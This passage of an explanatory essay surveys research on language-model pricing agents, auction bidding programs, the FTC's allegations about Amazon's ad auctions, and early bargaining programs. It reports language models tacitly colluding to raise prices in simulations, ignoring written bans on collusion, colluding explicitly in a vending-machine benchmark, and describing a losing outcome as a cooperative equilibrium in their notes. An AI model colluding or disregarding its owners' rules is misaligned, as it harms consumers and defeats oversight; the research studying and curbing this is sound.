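The notes were necessary because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Each model wrote down its plans and insights before setting a price, and the researchers pasted these notes into its next request. The researchers did not give the models the demand formula or tell them that their competitor was also a program, and the models could not send each other messages.

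The researchers compared two versions of the instruction that differed only in their last lines. The first, the profit wording, reminded the model that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting wording, encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 periods, over 21 runs each. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and collusive prices. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the collusive price, and joint profits came close to the maximum. Models with the profit wording also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting wording didn't give the models new knowledge.

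When two sellers with differently worded instructions competed, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the undercutting instructions charged less and earned more. An owner who tells a model to be careful about profits may therefore mostly benefit a competitor who gives no such instruction.

Another change of wording, telling the models that earlier profit is always better than later profit, left the average price at 1.69. In theory the price should have fallen, because a seller that cares less about future profits has less to fear from retaliation and so more reason to undercut. The models also mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before. Wording again had a large effect in a simulated auction, where bidders reminded that lower bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those reminded that higher bids win more often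 kept 0.6%.

GPT-4 is long outdated, so the researchers repeated the test with the profit wording on GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The effect persisted after two years of progress, although newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 too.

### Fear of a price war, or a habit?

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 sellers' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and most came from sellers with the profit wording.

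A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether the notes affected prices. They returned each run to an early period, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and let it set the price again. Across 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. It rose by 0.058 with the undercutting wording and 0.020 with the profit wording, probably because sellers with the profit wording were already cautious. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered the price by 0.038.

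The notes therefore influence prices, but their effects are small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the competitive price and the average price with the undercutting wording. So concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

The sellers' behaviour gives little sign of an actual threat. With the profit wording, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. With the undercutting wording, the cut was only about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but a seller that always chose its most profitable reply in this market would cut its price by about 4 cents. The models reacted less than ordinary competitors would, and far less than Dorner's standard of costly punishment requires.

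Their prices depended much more on what they had charged before. If a GPT-4 seller with the profit wording charged 10 cents above its usual price in one period, it still charged about 5 cents above it in the next. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, and the figure was 9 cents. Prices in that study were lower overall. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the undercutting wording.

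This looks more like a cautious habit than a commitment, because each model received a new request every period and could have answered with any price. The notes come closest to a commitment, since a plan written in one period affects the price in the next. But the model can rewrite the plan each period, and its rival can't read the plan.

### Differences between sellers

Coordination is unusually easy for two copies of the same model with the same instruction. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, therefore made the sellers differ in one respect at a time. They mainly used a 32-billion-parameter open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and ran each pairing ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They repeated some pairings five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

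| The two sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both told to value future profit | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both told to value only current profit | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One told to value the future, one not | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Larger and smaller model | 1.78 | – |
| Language model and trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | – |

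With DeepSeek, differences in patience or information removed more than half of the price increase. Competing against a Q-learning program removed nearly all of it, because the program's price kept jumping between values and the language model eventually lowered its own price. When the Q-learning program kept learning during the run, the price was a little higher, at 1.58.

The results for GPT-5-mini are harder to describe as fragile coordination. Its prices fell when the sellers differed, but they remained above the collusive price of 1.92. They were also poor choices, since each seller earns only about 7% more at 2.31 than under competition, and hardly anything at 1.05. The model seems to have matched "care about the future" with a high price and "care about now" with a low one, without calculating which price would earn the most.

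In one DeepSeek run, a seller that could not see its rival's prices kept its own at 1.60 because it had no reason to change it. The rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, close to the most profitable reply of about 1.53. Its written reasons mentioned how consistently the other seller had charged 1.60. The seller's fixed price was accidental, but it had the same effect as a leader's commitment, and the follower again charged slightly less.

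Keppo and colleagues also describe the larger DeepSeek model as a leader when it competes with a smaller one. In the run they report in detail, the larger model changed its price less often, and the smaller one gradually moved towards the larger one's price. But once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one behaved more like a follower, dropping to 1.75 to win more customers.

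Adding sellers also weakened the effect, though less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but with the same demand formula, the competitive price falls and the collusive price rises as sellers are added.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Collusive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
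| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the full collusive price. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but their lowest price still ended about 15% above the competitive level on average, rather than the 3% implied by the two-seller comparison.

### Who raises the price, and who profits

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested four-seller markets in September 2026, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning set to the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. It ran each of eleven mixes of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table gives the profit gain, on the same scale as for Q-learning, in markets where all four sellers used the same model. The last two columns pool all the markets in which a model appeared.

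| Model | Average opening price | Profit gain | Cuts its price after a new undercut, periods 2–30 | Same, periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 72% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 79% | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 24% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 1.87 | −15% | 23% | 30% |

GPT's figure is negative because it priced too high, not because it competed. Its prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the collusive price of 2.05, and drove customers away. GPT also destabilized the other models' pricing. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of 100 runs with it.

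In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models barely changed them. Gemini started and ended with the highest prices, so markets that included it tended to settle at higher prices. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 59%. The DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 24% in markets with only DeepSeek sellers.

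As in the example of the two shops, the follower gains more than the leader. Gemini earned less than the other model when paired with Claude or DeepSeek. DeepSeek earned the most. These rankings are fairly reliable. The evidence that adding Gemini raises a market's overall profits is weaker, because no pair's result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With one seller per model, the average profit gain was only 2%.

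Gemini's opening price resembles an early commitment in that the model sets it before seeing any rival's price, and a competitor who knew it was facing Gemini could predict it exactly. But the opening price doesn't bind Gemini, which changed its price in half of the next 29 periods. Prices stay up later because the models stop reacting, even to a rival who undercuts them.

That inertia was a mistake, at least for Gemini. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. Any one seller could have earned far more by cutting its price while the others kept theirs. The models' notes still described the situation as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

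A competitor may not care whether a rival's price reflects a commitment or a habit, as long as the price stays the same. If three sellers hold the collusive price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period by cutting its price to 1.50. A seller who knew that its rivals' models seldom respond could exploit this until their owners intervened. Price leadership by habit is therefore easier to exploit than leadership backed by a responsive rule like the one in Brown and MacKay's model.

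Whether models coordinate also depends on how their owners connect them to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each period could keep prices high. In another set-up, a model saw only a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices, and a program then drew from that mix for the next 25 periods. Two such models moved towards the competitive price.

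A model that must keep the same mix of prices for 25 periods is more firmly committed than one that chooses again each period, so a longer commitment does not by itself raise prices. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, because the two set-ups also gave the models different information.

The researchers paired a seller that saw the full history with one that saw only summaries and not its rival's prices. They call the resulting pattern anchor-and-harvest. The first seller sets a high price, and the second learns to stay just below it. Occasionally, the first cuts its price briefly to win some sales or jumps back to the maximum. Language models also set high prices against simple undercutting programs, which then raised their own prices in response. This closely resembles resetting on Amazon, except that nobody gave the language models a resetting rule.

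### Written bans and enforced rules

Telling the models not to collude would be the simplest remedy, but the results are mixed. When Keppo and colleagues gave two GPT-5-mini sellers that instruction, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, whose prompts used the profit wording, that someone was monitoring the market, and their average price fell only from 1.73 to 1.58.

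*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a ban had almost no effect. Two firms chose how much to produce of each of two goods, and the market set the prices. Firms can avoid competing by each specialising in one good, so the researchers measured how far the firms divided the market. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms, paired both with themselves and with each other. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times.

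| Condition | Average collusion score (0–4) | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44% |
| Ban enforced by a program | 1.82 | 6% |

When GPT-5 Mini competed with itself, its score was even higher with the written ban than without it, at 3.60 instead of 2.93. Yet Keppo and colleagues found that a model of the same name went further than their instruction required. The difference may be because a seller that sets prices can easily see that it should comply by charging less, while a firm that sets quantities may not recognise specialisation as collusion.

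In the third condition, a program checked the firms' output each round against published rules. It first issued warnings, then fined a firm 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and could suspend a firm from the market. The firms received notices about their status and the penalties. At least one sanction occurred in 81 of the 90 runs.

The enforcing program is the clearest example of a commitment in any of these experiments. The rules were in place before the firms first chose, the firms knew about them, and the program applied them automatically, with no later decision about whether a fine was worthwhile. By contrast, nothing happens to a model that ignores a written ban. However, the program penalised the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score the results, so the improvement may be smaller for other forms of coordination.

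Garra also tested a penalty that the models did not know about. A program reduced each seller's profit by the chance of detection times that seller's accumulated overcharge. The sellers saw only the reduced profit, and their notes showed no clear sign that they recognised a penalty. With the profit wording, the average price still fell to 1.51. Since the models knew of no rule to anticipate, they probably just learned that high prices earned less.

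A third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 had a larger effect. The two language models then charged 1.33 on average, below the competitive price of 1.38 for that market. Garra ran each treatment only seven times per wording and calls the estimates exploratory.

### Messages between sellers, and real shops

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices or quantities. Fish and colleagues contrast this with *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by the company Andon Labs on simulated vending-machine businesses run by language models. Those models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude explicitly. Explicit collusion requires neither a habit of caution nor a high opening price. But an agreement is not a commitment, since a seller can promise a high price and then charge less.

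An owner can't rule out either kind of coordination by asking the model. In October 2024, a paid version of ChatGPT answered that it would not help a user collude with other sellers. But in the experiments, GPT-4 had already set prices above the competitive level without being asked to collude, so an honest merchant could receive this assurance and still end up with high prices.

There is still little evidence from actual markets. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that commercial use was too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The later experiments are also simulations, and none tested the strongest models available in late 2026. But companies have started to use the technology. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares, and Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop.

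These deployments may bind their owners less than the simulations assume. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which a language model prepares a price change and a person must approve it. How firmly the owner is committed then depends on how often that person approves the changes, as with RealPage's rent recommendations.

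## What do automated bidders and auctioneers commit to?

In an auction, buyers set the price by bidding, and programs now do much of that bidding. A bidding program can commit its owner to pay up to a certain amount. The auctioneer commits to choosing the winner and calculating the price by a stated rule, and bidders rely on that commitment when they decide how much to bid.

### Two ways to charge the winner

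In an example from AdExchanger's *The FTC's Amazon Lawsuit Is Ad Tech's History Of Opacity Repeating Itself*, one advertiser bids $20 for an ad placement and another bids $10. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid of $20. In a second-price auction, the winner pays $10.01, just enough to beat the runner-up.

Suppose the placement is worth $20 to an advertiser. In a first-price auction, a bid of $20 leaves no profit, so the advertiser should bid less and hope it still wins. Advertisers call this bid shading. In a second-price auction, cutting the bid to $15 would not lower the price, and the advertiser would lose the placement if a rival bid $16. Its best bid is therefore its full value, whatever the others bid.

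Search engines and online shops usually sell several placements at once through a generalised second-price auction, which ranks advertisers by bid and relevance and charges each just enough to keep its position. Advertisers can sometimes do better by bidding less than a placement is worth to them, but they have much less reason to do so than in a first-price auction.

### eBay's proxy bidder

eBay has let a program bid for its users since the 1990s. A user enters a maximum, say $100 for a camera, and the program raises the user's bid in small steps whenever someone else bids, up to that maximum. If the next-highest maximum is $60, the user pays about $61. eBay lets users withdraw bids only in a few circumstances, so the user cannot back out if the price reaches $95.

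This commitment does little to deter other bidders, because they cannot see the maximum. It also binds the user in only one direction, since the user may raise the maximum later.

In theory, a user can enter a maximum on the first day and do nothing more. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels, 2002) found that many people instead wait until the end to bid. The study compared 240 eBay auctions for computers and antiques with 240 on Amazon, which also ran auctions at the time. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The last bid came in the final five minutes in 40% of eBay's computer auctions and 59% of its antiques auctions, but in only about 3% of Amazon's auctions.

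Late bidding is risky because the bid may not arrive in time. But it works well against people who raise their maximum each time someone outbids them. Suppose a rival would pay up to $90 for the camera but has entered only $60. If the user enters $100 on the first day, the rival keeps raising their maximum until it reaches $90, and the user pays about $91. If the user enters $100 five seconds before the end, the rival has no time to react, and the user pays about $61. Experts in antiques auctions have another reason to bid late, because others may take an expert's early bid as a sign that an item is genuine.

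Experienced eBay bidders bid late more often than beginners, which suggests that people learn the tactic. eBay and Amazon may have attracted different bidders, but *An Experimental Analysis of Ending Rules in Internet Auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) found the same pattern in the laboratory when only the ending rule differed. Some bidders now use separate software to submit their maximum in the last few seconds, so they still rely on a program to bid for them but withhold the commitment until nobody can respond.

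### What an advertiser tells its autobidder

An advertiser may compete in thousands of auctions a day, far too many to choose each bid by hand. Many advertisers therefore give a program called an autobidder a daily budget or a target, such as spending an average of $10 on advertising per sale. The autobidder, which is often run by the platform, predicts how likely each click is to lead to a sale and bids accordingly. Amazon (2026) reports that, on active campaigns for its main type of search ad, 80% of bid changes between 2019 and 2024 came within a day of a previous change. The target can stay the same while the bids change, so it commits the advertiser more firmly than any single bid.

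Suppose a shop earns $10 on each sale before advertising costs. Advertising can bring it 100 sales a day at $2 each, and another 100 at $14 each because a rival is bidding for the same customers. A typical autobidder buys as many sales as it can while keeping the average cost per sale at or below a target.

| Target cost per sale | Sales | Advertising cost | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200 | $1,600 | $400 |
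| $5 | 133 | $662 | $668 |
| $2 | 100 | $200 | $800 |

If the shop honestly states that it can afford $10 per sale, it earns half as much as if it states $2. The cheap sales bring down the average cost, so the program spends the savings on sales that lose $4 each.

A high target can still pay off if it makes the rival bid less. With a target of $10, the program can afford up to $18 for each expensive sale, while an owner bidding by hand would stop at $10. If the rival kept losing and its bids fell to $5, the shop would get all 200 sales for $700 and earn $1,300. Real bids can respond strongly to competition. In one study Amazon cites, an advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords, and competitors' average bids for them fell by about 83%, from $15.96 to $2.74. This is a single example that Amazon chose, and the advertiser stopped competing rather than bidding aggressively.

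In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan (2022) used proofs and simulations to analyse when users gain by misleading their own bidding programs. Each user states a value to a learning program, which over many auctions earns about as much as it would have by repeating the best single bid.

In second-price auctions, users can gain by misstating their values to their bidding programs. Suppose an item is worth $8 to one user and $10 to another. If both are honest, the first user's program almost always loses. If the first user claims a value of $12, that program wins instead. The other program then learns little, because every losing bid earns nothing, and its bids stay scattered between $0 and $10. If those bids average $6, the first user gains $2 per auction by exaggerating. The other user has the same reason to exaggerate, but if both do it, the winner may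 pay more than the item is worth to them.

In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best by telling their bidding programs their true values. The programs settle at a price close to the lower of the two stated values. The first user would still win by claiming $12, but would pay about $10 for an item worth $8. Learning programs thus reverse the textbook advice, which is to bid one's true value in a second-price auction and less than that in a first-price one.

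### When bidders' programs move together

Until 2002, the search company Overture sold advertising through first-price auctions in which advertisers could change their bids at any time, so their software could react to rivals all day. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky (2007) examined Overture's bidding records and found that bids often rose in small steps and then dropped suddenly, like upside-down Edgeworth cycles.

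With Michael Schwarz, they explained such cycles in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2007). In their example, the top position brings 200 clicks an hour and the second position 100. A click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to a third. The middle advertiser needs to bid only $2.01 to get a position, so the first bids $2.02, and the two then outbid each other for the top position. At about $3.01, the middle advertiser would earn $198 an hour in the top position, so it drops back to $2.01 to earn $199 in the second. The first advertiser then drops to $2.02, and the cycle starts again.

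This field evidence shows that programs and people responded to each other, but not that they coordinated. Each step is the advertiser's most profitable reply. Still, Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that Overture might have earned more without the strategic bidding.

Coordination is easier when competing advertisers use the same agency. Suppose clicks are worth $5 and $4 to two of an agency's clients, and $1 to an outsider. In a second-price auction for a single position, the winner pays about $4 if the clients compete, but about $1 if the agency keeps the second client's bid below $1.

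Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti (2021), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, looked for this effect in data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Agencies may gain market share because they bid well, so the researchers used changes in concentration caused by mergers between agencies. They estimated that the average rise in concentration from these mergers cut Google's revenue by about 11%. This is some of the stronger field evidence that a shared intermediary softens competition, although here the buyers benefit. The study doesn't establish how much of the effect came from deliberate coordination and how much from better bidding with pooled data.

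The evidence that separate learning bidders coordinate comes from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. The programs often settled on bids well below the item's value to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. A first-price bidder does best to outbid its rival by one small step, so both programs can return to low bids after a period of experimentation. The winner of a second-price auction pays the rival's bid, so lowering its own winning bid saves it nothing.

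Bids rose when Banchio and Skrzypacz told the programs the lowest bid that would have won, as Google began to do when its ad exchange switched to first-price auctions. A program can use this information to calculate what other bids would have earned. Knowing what the alternatives would have earned also made prices competitive in some of the pricing simulations, and it may explain why Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price bidders competed, since they learn from the results of bids they did not make.

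### When can bidders trust the auctioneer?

In a second-price auction, unlike a first-price auction, the auctioneer can overcharge the winner by lying about the runner-up's bid. If the top bids are $20 and $10, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the runner-up bid $19.98 and charge $19.99. The winner sees only its own bid, so it cannot detect the lie.

In *Credible Auctions*, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. They assume that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder separately, as a website does. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows exactly what it should pay.

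An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, can be credible too. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, and the auctioneer has set the most profitable minimum price, which is $10. The second-to-last bidder drops out at $12. The auctioneer could sell for $12 now, or pretend that someone else is still bidding and carry on to $14. The remaining bidder's value must lie between $12 and $20, so this bidder has a one-in-four chance of quitting before $14, in which case the auctioneer sells nothing. Pretending therefore earns $10.50 on average, less than the $12 from selling honestly.

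A sealed second-price auction removes this risk, because the bidder has already revealed how much it will pay. Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can have all three of these properties:

- each bidder bids only once
- bidding one's true value is always best
- the auctioneer has no reason to cheat

William Vickrey, who introduced the sealed second-price auction to economics in 1961, had already warned about false bids. He recommended showing the winner the runner-up's bid so that the winner could check the price, according to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*. An auctioneer could also keep its promise in order to protect its reputation, but this works only if bidders eventually notice when it breaks that promise.

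### The allegations about Amazon's advertising auctions

On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had secretly inflated prices in its search advertising auctions for over seven years. Amazon denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the claims. This consumer protection case is separate from the suit that covers Project Nessie. Amazon earned almost $69 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*.

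The plaintiffs say that Amazon told advertisers the winner would pay one cent more than the next-highest bidder. In 2018 or 2019, depending on the type of ad, it allegedly added what employees called a "soft reserve price" without telling advertisers.

Amazon confirms that it uses soft reserves, and describes a soft reserve as its real-time estimate of what a placement is worth. A winner who bids more than the estimate pays the estimate, and a winner who bids less pays its full bid. With bids of $20 and $10, an estimate of $15 raises the price from $10.01 to $15, and an estimate of $25 raises it to $20. Amazon also has a "hard reserve", a minimum that a bid must exceed to enter the auction.

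An auctioneer who sets an ordinary reserve price commits to a minimum by announcing it before anyone bids. According to the complaint, as PPC Land describes it, Amazon applied the soft reserve after the auction had produced a winner and a runner-up, and the winning bid was its only cap. If advertisers believed they were in an ordinary second-price auction, this is very close to the undetectable cheating that Akbarpour and Li analyse. Advertisers could have shaded their bids if Amazon had disclosed the rule.

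The complaint quotes an Amazon scientist who called the soft reserve "an invented auction participant". Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* quotes another internal document, which describes raising prices "beyond what would be organically achieved through advertiser competition".

The plaintiffs' main evidence is how often the winner of a Sponsored Products ad, Amazon's largest type, paid its full bid.

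| Period | Clicks charged at the full bid |
|---|---|
| Five weeks in September and October 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 30–40% |
| 2022 | 70% |
| Five weeks in October and November 2023 | 52–64% |
| 2024 | About 79% |

By 2024, most winners were paying as if in a first-price auction. Yet the complaint alleges that in February that year, an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost $5 when competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2. He was told that the price generally depended on the next-lowest bid, and he wrote back that he had bid $5 on every keyword.

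Advertisers had few ways to check whether Amazon charged them correctly. PPC Land reports that Amazon shows them neither the runner-up's bid nor the charge for each click. Automated bidding makes checking harder, since Amazon's tools can raise a bid by up to 900% for some placements. According to an internal document from 2020, an advertiser using such tools "doesn't even know what bid is being entered". An advertiser who leaves the bidding to Amazon's program therefore relies on Amazon both to bid well and to charge correctly.

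Bidders noticed a sudden change. The complaint alleges that Amazon effectively removed a limit on its surcharges on December 10, 2021, and that prices jumped over the next five days. More than twenty agencies and advertisers complained, and some agencies said pricing looked close to a first-price auction. In a draft reply, Amazon's team blamed shopping patterns around Black Friday. The plaintiffs also say that Amazon raised its surcharge limits during busy shopping periods, when higher demand would hide the increase. If so, Amazon's reputation protected advertisers from abrupt price increases but not from gradual or well-timed ones.

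In November 2026, the plaintiffs filed an updated complaint that revealed passages they had redacted. According to Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026), the FTC says the new material concerns an alleged scheme to manipulate auction results to meet financial targets. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports an allegation that Amazon raised advertising prices by as much as 250% to increase its worldwide revenue by $87 million. If an auctioneer adjusts its reserves to meet revenue targets, those reserves reflect more than its estimate of what each placement is worth.

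### Amazon's reply

Amazon says that nobody pays more than their bid and that soft reserves are common in the industry. It says its main campaign tool has described the bid as a maximum since 2018, and it attributes the outdated descriptions to a few training materials with small audiences. It also says that the average cost per click for Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation, while the rate at which clicks led to purchases rose 24% from 2021 to 2025.

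Dina (2026) points out in *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable* that both sides could be right, because the FTC's case is about disclosure and Amazon's answer is about outcomes. Amazon estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion between 2021 and 2025 compared with what they would have paid in an auction that ranks ads by bid alone. The plaintiffs instead compare Amazon's prices with the second price that its system had already calculated.

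Amazon's figures are also compatible with the alleged change. It says the average winning bid for these ads fell by 50% from 2019 to 2024, while the inflation-adjusted cost per click stayed flat. If the two averages cover the same clicks, winners paid at least twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019.

The main factual dispute is whether bidders respond to the stated rule or only to results. Amazon argues that advertisers and their tools adjust to what they pay and win, and could not plan around reserves that nobody can predict, "including Amazon or the advertiser". A learning program might lower its bids without knowing the rule. But the plaintiffs quote Amazon employees who said many advertisers bid far more than they were willing to pay because they assumed a second-price auction. According to the complaint, Amazon began shading its own bids aggressively as soon as a large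 ad exchange switched to first-price auctions.

Amazon researchers had studied this question in a paper, *How Do Advertisers React to Changes in Ad Auction Pricing?*, which appeared on Amazon's website in September 2024. The complaint alleges that a manager had it taken down.

PPC Land reports that in a separate case in September 2025, a federal court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. The court found that Google had raised text-ad prices gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal fluctuations. Because this is a court finding and not an allegation, it is stronger evidence that a large auctioneer has relied on bidders not noticing its changes.

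Amazon says that advertisers did not change their spending after news coverage of its auctions. But spending is a poor measure of whether they changed their bids, because an advertiser with a fixed daily budget can bid less per click and spend the same amount on more clicks.

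## Did bargaining programs built before language models hold fixed positions?

The best-documented bargaining programs built before language models seldom held one demand to the end. They conceded on a schedule or agreed to anything within preset limits. Researchers had been building bargaining programs for decades, and a few companies had used simple ones commercially. A program that never changes its demand may leave its owner with nothing, because a deal requires both sides to accept the same terms, whereas an auction can produce a winner even if no bidder compromises.

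### When stubbornness pays

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes bargaining in which neither side can commit itself. Buyer and seller take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both. In Schelling's example, the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $16,000 to the seller, so they are bargaining over $4,000. Suppose a gain that arrives one round later is worth 95% as much to the seller (δ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95) and 90% as much to the buyer (δ<sub>B</sub> = 0.90). If the seller makes the first offer, the seller's share of the $4,000 is:

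(1 − δ<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>S</sub>δ<sub>B</sub>) = 0.10 / 0.145 ≈ 69%

The seller therefore asks for $18,759, and the buyer accepts at once, gaining $1,241. He could refuse and gain $1,379 in the next round, but the delay makes that worth only $1,241 to him now. If the seller were as impatient as the buyer, the price would be $18,105. Demanding $19,500 would not help the seller in either case, because the buyer knows that the seller would rather settle than wait.

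In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's (2000) model, each bargainer has a small chance of being an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Ordinary bargainers can pretend to be obstinate, so a buyer can't be sure whether a seller would accept less.

Suppose two people each demand $60 out of $100, and waiting costs 1% a day. Whoever gives in gets $40, so waiting another day costs 40 cents. If the other person gives in first, waiting gains $20, so it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 2% chance of that happening that day. In equilibrium, each gives in at random at this rate. The longer neither gives in, the more likely each thinks it is that the other is obstinate and never will. If each began by thinking there was a 5% chance that the other was obstinate, any ordinary bargainer has given in after about 150 days. On average, neither does better than the $40 available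 on the first day.

A reputation for obstinacy helps a bargainer who has more of it than the other side. If the first person's chance of being obstinate is 10% and the second's is still 5%, the second gives in immediately half the time. The first person can then expect $50.

Researchers have used programs that hold fixed positions in laboratory bargaining experiments. *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) summarises a 2015 experiment by Embrey and colleagues in which some participants faced computer players that never conceded. Participants knew how likely this was, but not whether they were facing a computer. They imitated the stubborn programs, and agreements typically took longer as a result. After the researchers added a program that demanded 20, many more people demanded 20. A few inflexible programs may therefore make the people around them less flexible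 too.

### Conceding by the clock

Most early bargaining programs did not try to work out an equilibrium. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings proposed simple formulas for when to concede. One of them, in a slightly simplified form, sets a seller's price in round *t* of *T*:

price = opening price − (opening price − reservation price) × (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/β</sup>

The number β determines when the seller concedes. Here the seller opens at $200, will accept $100 and has ten rounds.

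| Round | Concedes late (β = 0.2) | Concedes early (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $137 |
| 2 | $200 | $128 |
| 5 | $197 | $113 |
| 8 | $167 | $104 |
| 9 | $141 | $102 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 |

On a graph, the late conceder's price stays almost flat for the first half of the negotiation and drops sharply just before the deadline, while the early conceder's price drops sharply at the start and then flattens. Researchers call the late-conceding rule "Boulware", after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to change it. The name is misleading because the program has conceded fully by the last round.

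Both rules are fixed in one respect, because the price depends on time and not on the buyer's offers. (Faratin and colleagues also proposed rules that copy the other side's concessions.) But a buyer who knows the schedule can wait and pay $100. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks against programs that conceded on a schedule, and the networks learned to exploit them. A program that concedes late is therefore better off if the other side mistakes it for one that will never concede.

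Suppose the buyer also uses the formula, opens at $60, and will pay up to $160. Each side accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make.

| Seller concedes | Buyer concedes | Round of agreement | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2 | $128 |
| Late | Early | 9 | $156 |
| Early | Late | 9 | $102 |
| Late | Late | 10 | $119 |

Each side gets a better price by conceding late, whichever rule the other side uses. Both owners therefore want a program that concedes late, and the programs reach a deal in the last round instead of the second. If one message is lost in that round, there is no deal. Even so, the seller would have reason to concede early only if two late-conceding programs failed to agree about nine times in ten.

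Researchers have entered programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition since 2010. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) credits the competition with setting the template for testing bargaining strategies against each other. The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, kept its demands high until shortly before the deadline. Such a program does well against opponents that yield, but two of them can run out of time before they agree. In a 2013 analysis of the 2011 contest, Tim Baarslag and colleagues found that the programs that adapted most to their opponents did not necessarily win. Tournament results depend heavily on which other programs enter, so HardHeaded's win doesn't show that conceding late would work if every program did it.

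### eBay's secret thresholds

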